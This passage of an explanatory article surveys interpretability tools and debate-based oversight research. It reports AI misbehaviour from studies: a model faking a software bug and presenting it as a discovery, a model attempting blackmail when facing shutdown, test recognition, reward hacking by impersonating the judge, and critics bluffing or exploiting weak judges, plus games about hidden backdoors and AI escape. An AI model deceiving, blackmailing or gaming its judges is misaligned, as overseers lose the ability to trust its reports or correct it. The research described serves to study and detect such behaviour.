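The reconstruction error on the left measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The sparsity penalty on the right charges for every unit of feature strength, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. (The columns of $W_d$ have a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using tiny strengths and long directions.)

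The toy example shows why the penalty is necessary. The activation (1, 0) is the deletion direction on its own. It is also the sum of the testing direction, the French direction and twice the deletion direction, because the three directions add up to zero. Both descriptions rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty is $\lambda$ for the first and $4\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the description with a single concept.

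Researchers then label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most, often with an AI model's help. Amodei's examples include a feature for literal or figurative hedging and one for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be at most about 3% of them.

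### From features to a graph

A list of active features doesn't show how the model gets from one concept to the next. To trace these steps, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a relative of the autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder copies an activation, while a transcoder imitates a computation: it reads the input to a layer's neurons and learns to predict their output. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one:

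$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of feature strengths at layer $\ell'$ and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the neurons at layer $\ell$. The training loss again combines a reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a "replacement model" that is easier for people to read. For a small 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, where the original was right with more than 80% confidence.

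To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms that make up the remaining difference between the two models. They also hold fixed the attention pattern, which determines how information moves between words. The influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is then a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

If a "Texas" feature had strength 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it would contribute 2 to that feature's input. An attribution graph shows the features as nodes and these contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes the weak ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

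*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised the whole connection from similar sentences. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that led to "Austin" without the Texas step.

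The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues intervened in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. They then found the model's California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had used only a memorised connection from Dallas to Austin, replacing the Texas features should not have produced the capital of California.

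The graphs can also contradict what researchers expect. When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. Injecting a different planned word at the line break changed the likely ending, but doing so elsewhere had no effect. The researchers found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

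### Probes and steering

A graph takes effort to build and read, and researchers often have a narrower question, such as whether an activation contains a sign of deception. A probe answers questions of this kind. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without some property and train a simple classifier to tell them apart. A very simple probe is the difference between the two averages:

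$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{property}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{no property})$$

Here $h$ is an activation, and a new activation scores highly if it points in the direction $v$. For the research agent, the examples could be reports with real results and reports with invented ones.

Probes take little compute, but each one measures only the property it was trained on, and it may pick up information that the model never uses for its answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read short passages in languages such as Spanish and had to either continue the text or name its language. An internal representation of the word "Spanish" appeared about equally often in both tasks. When the researchers replaced it with the representation of "French", the model named French as the language of the passage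 but still continued the text in fluent Spanish. A probe for "Spanish" would have fired in both tasks, although the representation affected the answer in only one.

Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour. Researchers add a multiple of it to the activation while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The intervention on Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests was also steering. Google DeepMind notes that the best steering direction for this came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and that sparse autoencoders did no better. With any such intervention, researchers have to check that the new behaviour comes from the concept they changed rather than a side effect. If a model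 misbehaves after steering, it may have stopped recognising the test, or the steering may have disrupted something else.

### Activations in words

Researchers have to train a probe for a particular question and label a feature to say what it represents, but some newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The research agent's supervisors could give the oracle the activations from the end of the agent's report and ask whether the score came from the logs.

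A natural language autoencoder doesn't need a question as input. One model describes an activation in text, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards both for a close match. The idea is the same as in a sparse autoencoder, but with text instead of a list of features.

These tools can express relationships that a single feature can't, such as "the writer expects the reader not to check". However, Gurnee and colleagues point out that they need much more compute and may confabulate, describing things the activation doesn't contain. If a description mentions that the agent knows its result is false, the activation may have encoded this, or the describing model may have inferred it from the rest of the text. Nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which words. Having a second model rebuild the activation from the description gives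 some protection, but that model might learn to ignore an invented sentence.

### Two visions

Researchers disagree about what these methods should achieve. Leo Gao of OpenAI defends *ambitious* mechanistic interpretability, which aims to fully understand how neural networks work. He argues that understanding the mechanism makes it easier to choose between explanations when a model's behaviour fits several of them, for example when a model may be scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate). He compares this to using a debugger instead of printing a few values and guessing. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better predict whether it will keep working on future models.

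Ambitious interpretability researchers look for circuits that are small enough to understand and faithful to what the network does. To test faithfulness, they replace everything outside the circuit with average values and see whether the network still performs the task. The main evidence that such circuits can be found comes from weight-sparse transformers. Transformers are the standard architecture for language models. In weight-sparse ones, training forces nearly all weights to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

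In 2022, researchers published a circuit for one simple behaviour of an ordinary language model. The circuit included over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and the researchers didn't attempt to explain the model's other layers. In weight-sparse models, Gao and his colleagues can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity using circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons, which a person can often understand in a day.

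The comparison isn't quite fair, because Gao's team trained its models to be readable. The method also doesn't scale to the models that companies sell. Gao hopes to produce an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and to apply what researchers learn from it to the next larger model. He also concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding, so researchers have to use weaker tests.

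Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to pursue near-complete reverse engineering, but announced in December 2025 that it had moved to a *pragmatic* vision. The team was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own. Most methods worked poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, such as long chains of reasoning and agents' use of tools. Each project now starts with a goal that would help advanced AI go well. The researchers then choose a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal, and try the simplest methods on it first. For example, if the goal is to stop models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress a current model's recognition that it is being tested.

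Sparse autoencoders were a major reason for this change. The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on them and measured success by how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given level of sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been a great result, but nobody knew how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. The team learned more from proxy tasks. For instance, it had expected classifiers built on a few features to hold up better on new kinds of data, but this was mostly false. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, but no longer thinks they justify so much of the field's effort.

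Critics reply that the pragmatic standard favours intervention over understanding. A method can improve a safety metric without teaching anyone how the model works. Sonnet 4.5's developers, for example, steered the model with a very incomplete picture of what was happening inside it, and Google DeepMind counts this in favour of the method. Work on a model's internals is also slower than black-box work, so if both are judged by the same metric, projects that explain a lot but improve little will lose support.

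Google DeepMind answers that a task can measure understanding directly. Researchers can look for a hidden goal in an auditing game, or predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop an unwanted behaviour. This works better for claims that people can test today than for Gao's argument that understanding will carry over to future models, which no current task can test. Google DeepMind recommends limiting open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task to validate it, and a project like an interpretable GPT-1 would hardly fit within that limit. The team still accepts ambitious work as one bet among several, and claims only that an additional researcher will probably achieve more with the pragmatic approach.

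### The 2027 target

In April 2025, Amodei announced that Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the long run, he wants a "brain scan" for AI models that has a high probability of finding flaws such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would fix the problems and scan the model again. The scan would have to be more reliable than most pragmatic projects aim for, but it wouldn't require a complete explanation of the network. Despite the 2027 target, Amodei was willing to bet strongly only on success within 5 to 10 years. He worried that this would be too late, because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

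The study by Gurnee and colleagues, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarised that July, is a good indication of how far the work has come. It introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. The researchers measure how a tiny change to an activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, changes the final layer at that position and all later ones. They then average the effect over a thousand prompts:

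$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's normal output step gives a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out concepts that the model could put into words in many contexts, instead of effects specific to one prompt.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list contains "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps changed the top answer to match the new concept 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers.

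The swap could have worked only because the direction for "ant" happened to contain a little of the direction for "6", in which case the researchers would have been inserting the answer themselves. To check, they compared the swap with swapping the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network, which suggests that the model used the concept to compute the answer.

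The words on the list make up only a small part of the activations, with the most active word directions together accounting for at most 10% of the variation at any layer. But this part affected multi-step reasoning more than the rest did. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for the intermediate concepts in 90 two-step questions and split each probe into a part made of word directions and a remainder. Swapping the word part changed the answer on 61% of the questions, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from affecting the word part at later layers, swapping the remainder changed the answer on only 6%. They compare this arrangement to global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when it is broadcast to many processes in the brain, but they take no position on whether models have experiences.

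They also used the lens on cases closer to the research agent. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in software, failed, and decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the bug, before any word suggesting deception appeared in its own text. In another, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

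When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "simulation" and similar words, blackmail attempts rose from 0 in 180 runs to 13. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. In his part of the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Nanda suggests the simpler explanation that removing these directions makes it harder for the model to write that it is being tested, and that what it writes affects what it does next. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about silent reasoning than the spider example, where the model gives its answer in a single word. And since Sonnet 4.5 usually wrote that it recognised the test, supervisors could have learned this without looking inside the model.

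Gurnee and colleagues also tried to change these internal representations through training. They trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, then tested it without any interruption. On 27 transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug, the average dishonesty score of its progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the fake as real. Removing the directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. Nanda thinks several theories would have predicted this result, so he doesn't count it as much evidence for the lens in particular.

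Nanda and two junior researchers replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. He is convinced that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens can partly read it. He expects the tool to be better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them, and to raise many false alarms and miss some important things. He wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation, but adds that basically no interpretability technique helps every time. Gurnee and colleagues likewise don't claim that monitoring with the lens would be enough. With 2027 a few months away, researchers have better tools for deciding what to investigate, but none of these results shows that they can reliably detect most problems.

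### What the explanations leave out

Current explanations cover a small part of the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even for those examples, the graphs show only a fraction of the mechanism and don't explain why the model moves information from one word to another.

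Partial coverage can still be useful. An engineer can find a bug without understanding the whole program, and the researchers who steered Sonnet 4.5 understood very little of it. But it matters a great deal which part is missing. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue a text with lines of fixed width, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. The model broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked it how long a line was, numbers appeared and determined the answer. So in routine tasks, the model can use information that the lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become just as routine if training reinforced it enough.

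An explanation may also be unfaithful, because a replacement model can reach the same output as the original in a different way. Researchers usually address this by testing the explanation on the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas. They decided on the labels before they saw the results of the interventions. They also trust effects on the model's final output more than effects on its features, because their method guarantees some of the effects on features. A successful test still shows only that a step matters. The Sacramento result is good evidence that the model used Texas, but it doesn't show how much the shortcut contributed. Failed tests are also hard to interpret, because when researchers disable one component, others often take over some of its work, so an important component can look unimportant.

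Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a more general objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large neural networks are complex systems, so people can't work out their overall behaviour by analysing the parts, and that a very large model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Lindsey and colleagues accept that models are as intricate as living things, but point out that biologists have learned a great deal by using better instruments to describe particular mechanisms, without reducing an organism to a simple theory.

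The biological comparison supports claims about particular mechanisms, such as that a model used Texas to find Austin or that an agent took a score from its logs. But to establish that an agent will never sabotage its research, somebody would have to rule out a hidden mechanism anywhere in the network that could change the answer. Complexity is a much bigger obstacle for this broader claim, and Gao's small circuits don't yet come close to overcoming it in a commercial model. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept looking inside the model but recommend starting from high-level representations spread across many neurons, as probes and steering do.

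## Does debate help a weaker judge reach the right answer?

The theorems assume debaters who play well and a judge who reliably settles the last small dispute. Only experiments can show how closely real models and judges meet these assumptions. Until 2024, the results depended mainly on whether the judge could see the evidence. The studies from 2026 use much stronger models, and some train these models on the judge's verdicts, as originally proposed.

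### Experiments up to 2024

In most of the early experiments, the debaters could quote from a short story that the judge could not read. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single debater argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. A judge who simply guesses is therefore right half the time under either procedure.

Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one- and two-turn debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) found gains with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4 debaters. Khan and colleagues (2024) found gains with language models as debaters, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), from Google DeepMind, extended the tests to mathematics, code and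 logic tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, the gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Part of the earlier success probably came from debaters giving judges evidence they lacked, rather than helping them check arguments.

Irving raises another objection to the results of Khan and colleagues. Their system checked quotes against the story, so the judge could tell real passages from invented ones, but honesty still won when the check was switched off. A competent liar should have benefited enormously from being able to make up evidence, so this suggests that the models were weak liars. If so, the results don't show that the game itself made honesty the best strategy, because the experiment didn't test it with a good liar.

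Training is one way to make models debate better. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small open model to convince a judge roughly as capable as GPT-4. As the debaters improved, they used more evidence from the text. By contrast, models trained as consultants became more repetitive and learned arguments that convinced the judge they had trained with but not other models.

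### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, returned to the harder case, where nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. A critic running on the same model reads the solution and says whether it agrees. They argue for two rounds, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

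Plain accuracy flatters a judge who approves everything, so Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1. It starts from a score for each type of verdict:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

For the verdict "correct", $TP$ counts the correct solutions that the judge accepts, $FP$ the wrong solutions it accepts, and $FN$ the correct solutions it rejects. Calculating F1 the same way for the verdict "incorrect" gives a second score, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 60%, but its two F1 scores are 0.75 and 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

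Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of debater and judge. Under their main prompt, debate beat consultancy by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points on three pairings and did not differ significantly from it on the other two (+1.4 and −0.2). One of the 14-point gains shrank to 7.3 points when they gave the judge a simpler prompt. Their update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds three sets of mathematics results. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 when it saw only the solution, when it also read the proposer's defence (consultancy), when it read just the critic's first statement, and when it read the full debate.

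| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's first statement | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
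| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The first row has the most impressive result. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one in eight of these puzzles by itself, but with a critic's help it reached a macro-F1 of about 0.9 when judging a much stronger model's solutions.

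In the mathematics rows, the benefit of debate depends heavily on what it is compared with. With gpt-oss, full debate beat consultancy by 6 points, but the judge did just as well when given only the solution. The proposer's defence had persuaded the judge to accept wrong solutions, and the critic only undid that effect. Compared with the solution alone, full debate helped by 15 to 19 points in three rows and by 5 points in a fourth. In the other four, it made almost no difference or did harm.

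A commenter on the update objected that macro-F1 might favour debate because it gives higher scores to judges who divide their verdicts more evenly. To test this, Elasky and colleagues calculated how random judges with the same acceptance rates would have scored on the code task. Their scores were 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, a gap of about 1 point, compared with the actual gap of 14. Plain accuracy was also higher with debate, by about 11 points on both sets of puzzles and by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pairing on code. On mathematics, that pairing gained only 2.5 points of accuracy, so part of its 15-point difference in macro-F1 reflects the choice of measure.

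For debate to help, it was not enough that the debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, since this was true of every debater model, including those in pairings where debate failed. The critic also had to classify solutions more accurately than the judge did from the solution alone, as it did in the three successful pairings of the original study. In the pairings that did not gain, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better, so neither judge had much to learn.

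The judge also had to check the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see whether judges worked through the problem themselves or just summarised what the debaters had written. In the successful pairings, judges did their own checking in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. There were only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the data can't show which condition matters more.

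The first condition should become easier to meet as critics improve, but the second is more worrying. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. In the update, the larger Qwen pairing's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop must come from the questions, since those that fool the critic are probably harder. Even so, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges are mostly accepting the critic's opinion without checking it, although the prompt told them to verify it.

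Adopting the critic's opinion without checking it works well when the critic is trying to be right. These critics were free to agree with the proposer and had not been trained to win. The commenter called the setup "a scaffolded grader", and the researchers accept that it isn't adversarial. A judge who relies on a good critic is in the same position as the judge in OpenTrust, whose verdicts would be accurate only because the model usually argued for the truth.

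In the successful pairings, rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges reached the same one in 94% to 99% of cases whether they read the whole debate or only the critic's first statement. The halving game depends on the exchange because each reply narrows the dispute, but here a critic could name an input on which the program fails, and the judge could check it. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest the shorter sequence of answer, critique and verdict for labelling answers, though they leave open whether further turns would be useful in training.

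### Training on the judge's verdicts

A judge may assess a model's current answers accurately but do much worse after training has selected for answers that fool it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training the judge was weaker than the model it supervised.

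In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. In the debate version, the same model also plays Bob, who reads the solution and writes a short critique before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times, and the two players split the reward in proportion to the votes, so if Alice gets six votes, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure results, except in a third version that rewarded Alice directly for correct answers and served as an approximate upper limit.

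To see whether Alice was fooling the judge, they tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{C \times W \times A \times R}}$$

$C$ and $W$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers, $A$ and $R$ are the numbers that the judge accepts and rejects, and $TN$ counts the wrong answers that it rejects. The other letters mean the same as before. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge who guesses scores about 0. Suppose Alice gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 65 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.63. Later in training, Alice still gets 70 right, but she has learned to sound so convincing that the judge accepts 68 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones. Her reward rises from 0.75 to 0.93 although she is no better at mathematics, and the MCC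 falls to 0.25. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a falling MCC.

That is roughly what happened in the baseline. The reward kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% with the true answers as the reward. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

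$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

Two points is a small gain, and the evidence for its exact size is limited. The debate figure pools four runs, the baseline pools three, and the upper limit comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability after the peak matters more than the gain. Developers usually use an AI judge because they have no true answers, so they can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

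In the baseline, Alice learned to write comments in the judge's voice, as if the judge had already ruled in her favour. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice didn't impersonate the judge late in debate training, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

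Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. He learned to point out steps that Alice had really skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of the problem. One version of his instructions told him to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because his reward depended only on Alice losing. Training for reward had a better effect when the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because that won more votes. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, because an instruction is easier to override than a habit from earlier training.

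These results required a limit on the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words fixed this. Kenton and colleagues think that without a limit of some kind, training on debate will by default produce debaters that exploit the judge. However, some errors take more than 150 words to explain. A critic of the research agent's report might need a page to show why a test score is misleading.

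The team also weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Bob then bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply had made no difference with the normal judge, but it made the weakened judge more reliable and raised Alice's accuracy almost to the level she had reached with the normal judge and no reply. This may explain why rebuttals did not help in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, whose critics had never learned to bluff.

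It was also hard to train Bob to help the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded him for classifying Alice's solutions correctly, and he learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy to learn from. Whatever the cause, a critic can identify a wrong answer and still fail to convince the judge, which limits how much the judge can gain from a better critic.

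Simpler remedies did worse than the baseline. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered accuracy. Critics that didn't learn alongside Alice were no better than having no critic. However, Gould and colleagues (2026) found that optimising the critic as well as the proposer added little. They imitated training by generating many candidate texts and keeping the ones that did best. This method may never produce the tricks that emerge over a long training run, so a fixed critic would have fewer tricks to catch.

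### The critic as the exploiter

Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result from a similar experiment, in which they trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emphatic terms, calling correct work incomplete or insufficient. In the longer version of the game, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

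A proposer can improve even as the judge gets worse, as long as the reward still favours correct answers over wrong ones. If the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, the proposer still does better by being correct, even though most correct solutions are rejected. The danger is that this difference will eventually disappear, and the reward will then no longer train the proposer to be correct.

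Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model in this experiment could already solve most of the problems, and think this led the researchers to handicap it by restricting its reasoning. The problems Kenton and colleagues used left more room for learning. Wells and colleagues instead blame the rules, which reward the critic only for rejections and give it the last word. Bob had the same incentive and the last word, and he dominated the game until Google DeepMind limited his word count. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. An unrestricted critic exploited the judge in both, and a crude word limit prevented this in one. A word limit may not contain a critic that can mislead someone in 50 words.

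### People and models as judges

In these training studies, the judge was an AI model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with people. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. Five experiments with people had 507 participants in total, and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

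People who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while those who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant (p = .028), but it is easy to overstate because the group was small and started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. Afterward, the two groups differed by only about 9 points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size.

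Combining several people's answers helped more. When small groups voted after reading debates, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Across the debate and deliberation experiments, 75.0% of post-debate judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct, compared with 61.3% of all post-debate judgements. Supervisors could act on these confident judgements and send the rest for closer checking, although only 27.6% of judgements met the threshold.

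Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to begin with a true or false belief about the topic. Debate then raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false. These shifts may reflect obedience more than persuasion, because the researchers told the model to argue from its assigned perspective, although they also told it to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough.

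The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Strong AI judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they could learn little from the debate, and it could still confuse them. The type of claim may also matter. If a critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge can run the program on that input. When two articulate debaters disagree about what happened in the 1970s, a judge without access to sources can only decide which account sounds more plausible.

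Debate may work poorly because the models compete. Disagreement resolution, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, borrows from human mediation. The models look for exactly where they disagree, examine the evidence on each point, and either reach agreement or identify the central disagreement for the judge. In its developers' tests, non-expert judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. However, cooperation removes the main protection in the original design, because if both models have the same reason to mislead the judge, rewarding agreement gives neither a reason to expose the other.

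### As the gap widens

Each of these experiments has a particular gap between debater and judge, and the hope is that scalable oversight will keep working as the gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly success declines. They had models of varying strength play four games in which an overseer (the Guard) tries to thwart an opponent (the Houdini). In Debate, the Guard is the judge. In Mafia, a group of villagers has to find the killer among them. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for a hidden malicious function in a program, and in Wargames it tries to prevent a fictional AI from escaping its developer.

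They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two ratings:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

If the Houdini's rating in a game is 400 points above the Guard's, the Guard wins one time in eleven. Each model also has a general rating from a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots, and the researchers estimated how skill at each game rises with that rating. In Debate, stronger models were better judges but barely better debaters. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the Guard, mainly because stronger models were more likely to write a working backdoor.

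Engels and colleagues then considered oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which goes on to check a stronger one still. Smaller steps are individually safer, but every one of them has to succeed. Two steps with an 80% chance each give only 64% overall. For a general gap of 400 points, and the best number of steps, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Estimated oversight success |
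|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

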